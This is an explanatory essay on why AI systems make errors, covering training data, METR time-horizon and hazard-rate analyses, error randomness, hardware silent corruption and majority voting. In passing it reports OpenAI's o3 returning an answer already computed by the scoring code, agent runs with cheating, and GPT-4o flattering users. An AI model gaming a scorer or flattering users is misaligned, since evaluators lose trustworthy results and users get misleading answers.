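People make mistakes at every stage of building a learned system, beginning with the training text, and these add to the errors described so far, which can occur even if nobody makes a mistake. Models can learn falsehoods from their training text, a problem Kalai and colleagues call "Garbage in, Garbage out". Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested for this in 2021 with 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of a myth or misconception. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human, and the largest models tended to be the least truthful, presumably because they had learned the popular answers better. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training has since reduced errors of this type. But Daniel Alber and colleagues (2025) found that replacing just 0.001% of a model's training text with medical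 misinformation made the model more likely to repeat medical errors.

Wrong labels have a similar effect. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the test-set labels were wrong across ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. Such errors distort the scores developers use to choose between systems, as the faulty answer keys in τ-bench did.

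During post-training, many systems also learn from people who rate their answers, and raters can reward bad answers. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers before and after training on human approval. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. On questions about long passages of text, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

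Developers can also train a system to predict the wrong thing. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its makers wanted it to find the sickest patients but trained it to predict medical costs, which seemed a reasonable substitute. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program ranked the Black patients lower. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program predicted costs quite well, so in Turing's terms it was working properly but reaching false conclusions about who was ill.

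Finally, the code around a model can contain ordinary programming faults. For several weeks in August and September 2025, users complained that Claude models had got worse. Anthropic found three bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different job, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third sometimes removed the most probable token from the candidates.

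The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about factories and power plants. She wrote that human error can also come from a system's designers, whose mistakes can become a major source of trouble once the system is running. Designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and inefficient and try to replace them, but they leave operators with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are likely to be difficult.

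Automation still has benefits. A designer can take months over a decision that an operator has to make in seconds, and can test it before anyone depends on it. Correcting a designer's error also corrects it everywhere the system is used, but until then the error recurs in all of those places. If a programmer rounds in the wrong direction, the mistake affects every account the software handles, whereas a tired clerk's slip in addition spoils only one total.

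### Human biases in language models

Since language models learn from human writing, they might pick up human habits of thought. Psychologists have tested this by giving models the same problems they give people. Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski (2023) used reworded versions of puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. In that puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. As OpenAI's models grew more capable, they at first became more likely to give the tempting wrong answer, but the models behind ChatGPT largely avoided it.

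Other biases have lasted longer. Simon Malberg and colleagues (2024) ran 30,000 tests for 30 biases, including anchoring, on 20 models, and found each bias in at least some of them. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared four models with people on moral dilemmas. The models had a stronger omission bias than people, which is a preference for doing nothing over an equally justified action. Unlike the human participants, the models were also biased towards answering "no", so a model could reverse its advice when the researchers asked whether to refrain from an action instead of whether to take it.

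These findings complicate Lieder and Griffiths's account of bias in people. If a person anchors because further thought isn't worth the effort, the bias at least saves effort. A model that has learned to anchor from text may do so even when it has computation to spare, in which case the bias saves nothing. The tendency to say "no", which Cheung and colleagues think probably comes from post-training, is not a human bias that the model has copied.

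### Learners that surpass their teachers

A language model trained on human output may still be more reliable than humans, because it learns from millions of people who don't all make the same mistakes. A Machine that perfectly imitated one person would be no more reliable than that person, because it would copy their mistakes.

Suppose 60% of the people who write about some question give the right answer and the rest give various wrong ones. A model that reproduces these proportions will be right 60% of the time, like a writer picked at random. If it always gives the most probable answer instead, it will be right every time. The surveyor from earlier, whose valuations were £3,000 too high with a scatter of £4,000, offers the same lesson for numbers. Averaging n independent surveyors like her gives

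mean squared error = shared bias² + scatter²/n

so 100 of them would have an error of 9.16, compared with 25 for one. The scatter almost vanishes and the shared bias stays. If 60% of writers believe the same myth, choosing the most probable answer makes the model wrong every time, which is worse than picking a writer at random.

Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict moves in chess games between weak players, all rated 1000 or below. When they set the temperature low, so that the model nearly always chose the most probable move, it played at a rating of about 1500. Weak players sometimes blunder, but they seldom make the same blunder in the same position, so the most common move is often sound. A model trained on games between players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them in this way, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the games.

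Learners can also overcome bad labels if the errors are random. David Rolnick and colleagues (2017) trained a network to read handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. It still read more than 90% of new digits correctly, because the random labels were spread evenly over all ten digits, while the correct labels for any given digit were always the same. The cost program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could not overcome its errors because they all ran in the same direction.

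Averaging can only bring out what the sources already contain. To do better than its sources, a system needs another way to check its answers, and in some fields a program can check them. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) trained one Go network on the moves of human experts and another, AlphaGo Zero, only on games against itself, with the winner determined by the rules. AlphaGo Zero was the better player within a day, even though the first network was better at predicting experts' moves.

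The same method works for language models when software can check the answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had learned from ordinary text and trained it further on mathematics and programming problems, rewarding it mainly for correct final answers. Its score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% without any human examples of how to reason.

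A system trained on human data can be more reliable than people, but only where people don't all make the same errors or where results can be checked. The check also has to measure what people want. In 2025, the evaluation group METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster, and in one run the model found the answer that the scoring code had already calculated and returned it. Much office work can be only partly checked. Software can confirm that an expense claim adds up and has a receipt, but to judge whether the dinner was really for a client, it has to learn from people's decisions about earlier dinners.

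## How errors add up over long tasks

Judging an expense claim takes one decision, but closing a company's accounts takes hundreds, and a mistake in any of them can make the final figures wrong. If a bookkeeper gets each step right 99% of the time and never catches a mistake, the chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A machine can therefore look dependable on short tasks and still fail at most long ones. To be more reliable than people at a whole job, it must also match them on long tasks.

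### Timing tasks on people

METR studies this by comparing agents' success with the time people need for the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon describes how hard the task is rather than how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

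METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. (Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.) Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

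chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, T50 is the agent's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If T50 is two hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of success on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

An agent with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length can have different chances on individual tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. It resembled both agent A, which always fails the same tasks, and agent B, which fails at random.

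METR times people who are new to the project, so it compares them to new employees or freelancers. Someone familiar with the project would often be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most office work, with clear instructions and results that software can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

### The latest estimates

In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

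METR (2026) explained in January that it reads the 80% horizon from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, rather than measuring it separately. The curve has only two adjustable numbers. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, which can lower the agent's estimated 80% horizon even if it has not become worse at short tasks.

In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so a few results on those tasks can change the estimate greatly. In June, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at about 11 hours when counting runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours when excluding them, and more than 270 hours when counting them as successes. METR did not consider any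 of these figures robust.

In November, METR added much longer tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. However, most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, and the models did less well where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*).

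Horizons on everyday work seem to be much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At 80% success, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes and nine minutes. The comparison suggests that a horizon of a working week on METR's tasks is a poor guide to how long an agent can work dependably in an office. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because it mixes different kinds of task.

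### A constant chance of failure

Someone who hands the company accounts to an AI agent will usually want it to succeed far more than 50% of the time. The longest task an agent can complete 99% of the time depends on how its chance of failure grows with task length.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far, and Ord suggested that each agent's hazard rate is roughly constant. Suppose an agent has a probability q of getting through any one minute's worth of human work. Its chance of completing a task of t minutes is q^t. This equals one half when t is T50, so q must be (1/2)^(1/T50), and the chance of success is

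S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T50)

The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, because success halves with every further T50 of task length. To find the horizon for any other success rate p, we can solve the equation for t:

horizon at p = T50 × ln(p) / ln(1/2)

An agent that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes. Each additional nine in the success rate divides the task length by about ten, so the agent would reach 99.9% only on tasks shorter than a minute and a half.

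This explains why an agent that can do a day's work may not be able to do two. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord thinks a constant hazard would arise if long tasks consisted of many steps and failing any one of them ruined the result. A constant hazard would also suggest that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

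Agents would still become highly reliable if their horizons kept growing. In this model, the 50% horizon is about 69 times as long as the 99% horizon, or a little over six doublings. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, then in about 22 months new agents would succeed 99% of the time on tasks that today's agents complete 50% of the time.

The constant-hazard model fitted the data from early 2025 reasonably well. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI system at the time, were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. But METR's February estimates for Opus 4.6 give a ratio of only 0.07. People did not fit the model even in 2025. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

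### If the hazard falls during a task

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive. It adds one number, k, which allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = exp(−ln 2 × (t/T50)^k)

When k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's original model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model and for people. He estimated it at 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that the hazard was probably not constant and put k at about 0.6 for most agents.

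The table shows what these values imply if the 50% horizon is 16 hours in every case.

| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 96% | 88% | 78% |
| Success on a 16-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 64-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

If an agent and a person had the same 50% horizon, the agent would therefore be more reliable on tasks shorter than that horizon, and the person on longer ones. If fatigue were people's main weakness, we would expect the opposite, since tiredness should hurt them most on long tasks. Hamilton's explanation is that people who understand a task well enough to get through the beginning seldom fail later, perhaps because they are better at correcting their mistakes, whereas agents keep making random errors throughout. He also found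 no link between a model's size and its k. Larger models had a lower hazard overall, but their hazard didn't fall any faster during a task.

The last row of the table should be treated with caution, because people can plainly do tasks longer than 0.6 seconds with 99% reliability. In HEART, the method for estimating human error, a trained person makes a mistake only once in 2,500 attempts at a completely familiar task. METR's tasks are harder than that, but the figure suggests that a Weibull curve fitted mainly to tasks of minutes and hours is a poor guide to very short ones.

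Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the available results about equally well, with each fitting better for seven of 14 language models. But Ord notes that the Weibull curve can give a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's, and concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 very easy tasks to distinguish the curves by the failure rates they predict.

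METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. Faulty tasks would also affect the measurement much more. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in them, no agent could score above 98%, so even a perfect agent would have a measured 99% horizon of zero.

### Mixed abilities and mixed tasks

The difference between people and agents may also come from how METR combined the results. METR has a separate curve for each model but pools many people into one human curve, and Ord pointed out that pooling can make a constant hazard look like a falling one.

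Suppose half the people in a test have a half-life of one hour, the other half have a half-life of 16 hours, and everyone's hazard is constant. On a three-hour task, 12.5% of the first group and 88% of the second succeed, for an average of 50%. On a 12-hour task, almost nobody in the first group succeeds but 59% of the second group do, for an average of 30%. That is close to the 31% in the table for people at four times their 50% horizon. Nobody in this example becomes less likely to fail as the task goes on, but the weaker group accounts for most of the early failures.

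In METR's results, people could also fail by giving up or by running out of time after eight hours, while the agents in the original study failed only by submitting wrong answers. So Hamilton's k of 0.37 is weak evidence that people correct their errors better than agents do.

Pooling also affects the agents' curves, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent had a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half, its results would look just like those of the two groups of people.

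The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

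Zhao (2026) proved the point about pooling in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If β in METR's curve is 1 or less, the curve could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard but differ in difficulty. More generally, if tasks differ in difficulty, a fitted k only sets a lower limit on the k within each task. An agent with a fitted k of 0.6 could have a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during every task. All three would produce exactly the same curve, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

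Repeating each task can help, though. If the hazard is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a two-hour task of the same difficulty once. If the hazard rises during a task, two one-hour runs are easier than one two-hour run, because neither reaches the second hour, when the hazard is higher. If the hazard falls, the two one-hour runs are harder. In general, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance of completing one task 2^(1/k) times as long.

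Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard falls. In the main analysis of the newer data, for the typical model, two runs of a task were equivalent to one run about 1.6 times as long, which points to a rising hazard. But this result is fragile, because none of the leading models showed a clear rise when Zhao used only the tasks METR had timed on people.

Zhao's method also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. He calls this the prefix assumption, and it can rarely be tested with METR's data because each task has only one length.

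### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the assumption in four experiments and registered their designs and main tests in advance. The models received a starting number and two lists. At each step, they had to multiply the current number by the next entry in the first list and add the next entry in the second. The numbers stayed between 0 and 9, so the arithmetic was easy, and a program could check every step. Each experiment used 100 fresh problems, with eight attempts at each length. Each 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem, so Zhao could compare accuracy on identical steps.

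In the first experiment, the model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The gaps were between 9 and 14 percentage points in the next two experiments, which used the same model. In the fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 points worse on the first 48 steps when Zhao asked for 96 steps rather than 48. Some of its longer attempts gave no readable answer, but counting all of those as correct would still leave a gap of at least 22.8 points.

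Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B seems to have come from the longer lists rather than from the request for more answers. The lists added only 144 tokens to the input, far fewer than the 32,000 at which most models in the NoLiMa tests lost half their accuracy. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half the effect. Accuracy also fell slightly when each step was a separate sum that used no earlier result, so errors carried over from earlier steps were not the only cause.

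Given these results, assuming a fixed success rate per step can overestimate an agent's chance of finishing a long task. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step has a 79% chance of completing 24 steps and a 62% chance of completing 48. If its accuracy per step drops to 98% on the longer task, its chance of completing all 48 steps is 38%.

When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct number after step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate fell back to about the level of a short task. In practice, someone would first have to make sure the number was correct. Both models are small, the task was artificial, and they used no tools, so the effect may be larger or smaller for leading agents doing real work. But the prefix assumption failed even in this simple exercise, so we can't tell from METR's curves and repeated runs whether an agent's hazard rises or falls within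 a task.

### Do errors become more random?

Long tasks may change the kind of errors that models make as well as the number. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into bias, the part that repeats, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. They call variance's share of the total error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

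The share of squared error due to scatter is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction. For the surveyor whose valuations were £3,000 too high on average, with a scatter of £4,000, it would be 16/(9 + 16), or 0.64.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about the models' own attitudes, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the software repairs, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed, to see whether a model failed the same tests every time.

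In all these settings, errors were more random on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more random. In contrast, telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and, for most models, made the errors slightly less random.

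The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all the questions. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they stayed about as random or became more so, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

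Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their summary of the work, they give the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Criticism and reply

Several critics objected to the word "incoherence" because the measure is the share of the error that comes from scatter, not the amount of scatter. Suppose the surveyor improves until her bias is £1,000 and her scatter £2,000. Her mean squared error falls from 25 to 5, but her error-incoherence rises from 64% to 80%. A nearly perfect system could score close to 100%, while one that always gives the same wrong answer would score 0%. A member of the research team agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise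 description.

One critic also said the paper reported its results on model size selectively. He argued that, in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were no more random than smaller models'. For Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, randomness fell with size on four of five groups of questions. He also thought the experiment with imitated procedures revealed little about whether a powerful AI would pursue the wrong goal, since the small models missed the target through lack of ability.

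Another criticism was that the finding on length might reflect the questions rather than the models. A short chain of reasoning may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long chain can make more of them seem plausible. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

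Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that parts of the blog post had been sloppy, apologised and revised it. He defended the paper itself. He described the relationship with size as complex, but noted that two of the three main comparisons showed more capable systems making more random errors. One of the two was a survey in which one group ranked AI models, animals and organisations by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. He called the finding on length extremely robust. He accepted that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent, and that developers are working hard to reduce total error, but said they are not trying to change how the remaining error divides between bias and variance.

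The critics are right that the study provides little evidence about how often systems with greater capabilities will fail, and its results on size are too mixed to support a general rule. Longer tasks had more random errors in every setting, although the cause is uncertain. If length does make errors more random, an agent's failures will shift from agent A's pattern toward agent B's as its tasks get longer.

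## Whether redundancy and checking can remove the errors

A system that makes mistakes can still give reliable results if the mistakes are caught before they do harm. Proponents of the view that a brain-scale machine would make no errors have to rely on such checking, because a learned system will sometimes reach false conclusions even when it works as designed. Engineers have long used redundancy to build dependable hardware from undependable parts, and proponents hope the same method will work for reasoning.

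### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Early computers ran on relays and vacuum tubes, which often failed. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how far good design could make up for unreliable parts. One of his examples is a memory cell that stores a signal by passing it round a loop. If the signal has a 1% chance of flipping on each cycle, the cell has only about a 57% chance of holding the right value after 100 cycles. With more cycles, that chance keeps falling towards 50%, which is no better than guessing.

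His remedy was to run three copies of a machine on the same input and accept the answer that at least two of them give. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the copies fail independently, the chance that the majority is wrong is

3η² − 2η³

If three copies of a system make errors independently, a majority vote among them reduces a 10% error rate to 2.8%. Nine copies, voting in three groups of three with a second vote on the groups' results, would reduce it to 0.23%.

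These figures assume that the votes are always counted correctly. If the vote-counter fails 1% of the time, one vote reduces a 10% error rate to 3.7%, and further votes can only bring it down to just over 1%, because the answer can't be more reliable than the vote-counter that produces it. If the vote-counter fails more than one time in six, repeated voting makes the output steadily worse.

Tripling the machine at every step is also impractical, because a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10^76 times as many parts. Von Neumann therefore proposed a second design, which carries each signal on a bundle of parallel wires and restores the majority at every stage. He calculated that about 20,000 wires per bundle would be enough for almost any practical purpose. In one of his examples, going from 14,000 to 17,500 wires made failures 1,600 times rarer.

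Von Neumann assumed that components fail independently of one another and of what the machine is doing, but he called this assumption unrealistic. His method also corrects only what Turing called errors of functioning. If the bookkeeper mistypes 70,764 as 70,664 and sends the figures to three adding machines, all three will show the same wrong total, 105,621, and a majority vote will not detect the mistake.

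### Chips that silently miscalculate

Some faulty processors give wrong results without stopping or reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Most software is written as if a faulty processor will always do one or the other. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) described the problem at Google, where a few processor cores in every several thousand machines occasionally miscalculate. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reported that Facebook had found hundreds of affected processors since it began looking in 2018. A defective chip can repeat the same error many times, although many engineers had blamed such errors on stray radiation.

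Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for months, so even rare faults occur regularly. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training to silent corruption, and that Google estimated one such event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that numerical problems and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, in another training job, which used about 32,000 GPUs. Meta encountered the problem again when it started using chips from a second manufacturer. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that after engineers dealt with this and other faults, models trained on the two makers' chips gave almost identical results.

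In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the training clusters of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In one case, engineers restarted the same training run ten times from the same saved model. The model's error suddenly jumped in at least six of the runs, at different points each time. Engineers who see this usually suspect their software and may spend weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist. Standard stress tests miss more than 60% of the defective chips. When the chips repeated the calculation that had exposed their fault, some failed every time, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million repeats.

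Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the chips went into service. Another 40% appeared about a year later, apparently because heavy use had gradually changed the electrical resistance of the circuits. Computers wear out, though more slowly than people tire, and the wear can cause errors that nobody notices.

ByteDance uses redundancy to find the faulty chips. It gives two groups of machines the same data and compares their results bit by bit, then uses a healthy group to work out which chip is at fault. The comparison works only if healthy chips agree exactly, so the company first had to remove harmless variation, such as differences in the order of addition. Zheng and colleagues report that the system has dealt with 40 incidents and that training can resume within about an hour. Redundancy therefore handles hardware faults fairly well, though they are still a nuisance for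 developers.

### Correcting errors of thought

*Increasingly bizarre typos?*, an essay on AI researcher Geoffrey Irving's website, extends the idea from circuits to thoughts. People make mistakes at many levels, from misspelling words to writing whole programs on a false assumption or holding wrong political views for decades. The essay predicts that a machine with deeper thought processes would make almost no mistakes, though one might expect it to make even stranger ones.

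The prediction rests on von Neumann's result that, once parts are reliable enough, a little more redundancy makes errors exponentially rarer. A moderate amount of redundancy is therefore nearly as good as an infinite amount. People have some error correction, but in many areas they have too little to benefit from this effect. An AI that designed itself would have no reason to leave those gaps. It could make the chance of error as small as it liked "whenever it desired", which in practice means on important decisions.

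This argument supports the strong version of the claim better than the fact that machines don't get tired. It allows for the possibility that the machine's first thoughts are wrong and explains how the machine could correct them. But the essay adds two caveats.

Correcting errors requires a way to recognise them, and nobody can say exactly what counts as an error in loose human thinking. The essay answers that recognising a mistake is often much easier than having the right thought. For example, a Sudoku puzzle that takes an hour to solve can be checked in a minute. The essay also cites P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. Nobody has proved this conjecture, and even a proof wouldn't show that everyday judgements are easy to check. A banker can quickly decide that a company will repay a loan, for instance, but may have to wait ten years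 to find out whether she was right.

The other caveat is that intelligence depends partly on creatively connecting ideas that are only vaguely related, and many of those connections are wrong. A long train of thought becomes incoherent if it contains too many errors, but suppressing them too strictly eliminates promising ideas before the thinker can explore them. The essay suggests thinking loosely at first and then, when the decision matters, making each step explicit to find the remaining errors. Mathematicians do this when they turn a hunch into a proof. According to the essay, people could avoid many more errors by doing this more often.

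This largely answers Turing's remark that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. The machine could make mistakes while it explores and become nearly infallible once it has checked its work. However, according to the essay, some valuable creative thoughts probably can't be formalized, so rechecking them may not reveal whether they are right.

### A million steps without an error

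In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues applied error correction to a language model playing the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models that try to write out a long solution in a single attempt go wrong within a few hundred moves.

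The researchers split the task into single moves. For each move, they sent a fresh request to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The request contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model replied with the next move and the new position. The system kept asking for replies until one answer had appeared three more times than any other, then went on to the next move. It threw away replies that were very long or badly formatted, because confused replies often had one of those faults.

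Suppose the right answer has a probability p on each vote, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance that the right answer wins is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

For any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one, so the odds that the right answer wins are (p/(1 − p))^k to 1.

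The table shows what this means for the whole puzzle if the model is right 99% of the time on each vote.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Average number of wrong moves | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | about 10,500 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

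Raising the required lead from three votes to four adds only about one vote per step. In the experiment, the model's error rate on short replies was closer to one in 1,000, so a lead of three was enough, and the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

Splitting up the task mattered as much as voting. If each request had covered 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one reply in 23,000 would have been entirely correct, and collecting enough correct replies to win a vote would have been very expensive. Short requests also avoid the loss of accuracy that Zhao found when the same steps were part of a longer task.

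However, a machine that needs four votes per step does four times as much computation as one that answers once. A brain-scale machine would therefore need four times as long, or three more machines of the same size.

The puzzle is also unusually easy to split into steps. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve it perfectly, and they gave the model the strategy to test whether it could carry out a plan. Someone closing a company's accounts, by contrast, often doesn't know all the steps until she is halfway through. The researchers have also had models propose ways of splitting a problem and then vote on the proposals, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. But they leave open whether some important problems can't be split into small enough steps.

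### When voting works

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one at each step. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the right answer's chance of winning to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten cuts it to less than 2%. One such step in a million-step run would probably ruin the whole run.

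An average error rate doesn't show whether such steps exist. The two agents described earlier were both 90% accurate. A three-way vote would raise agent B's accuracy to about 97% because it fails at random, but agent A's would stay at 90% because it always fails the same task.

GPT-4.1 mini's errors on separate attempts were close to independent. In two runs through the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it got no step wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, a few steps had much higher error rates than the others for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. When Meyerson and colleagues kept the very long replies and repaired the badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than expected if errors were independent.

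If Hägele and colleagues are right that errors become more random as tasks get longer, voting could remove a larger share of errors on long tasks than on short ones, but the consistent errors would remain.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

When one model keeps making the same mistake, asking other models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Picking at random from the three wrong options would give 33%. On a larger leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Errors overlapped more between models from the same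 company. They also overlapped more between more accurate models, even when those models had different makers and designs.

Some overlap is natural because multiple-choice questions usually include a tempting wrong option, but the overlap can be very large. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 more recent models 305 questions with four options each. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. The weaker models outvoted it on questions it had answered correctly.

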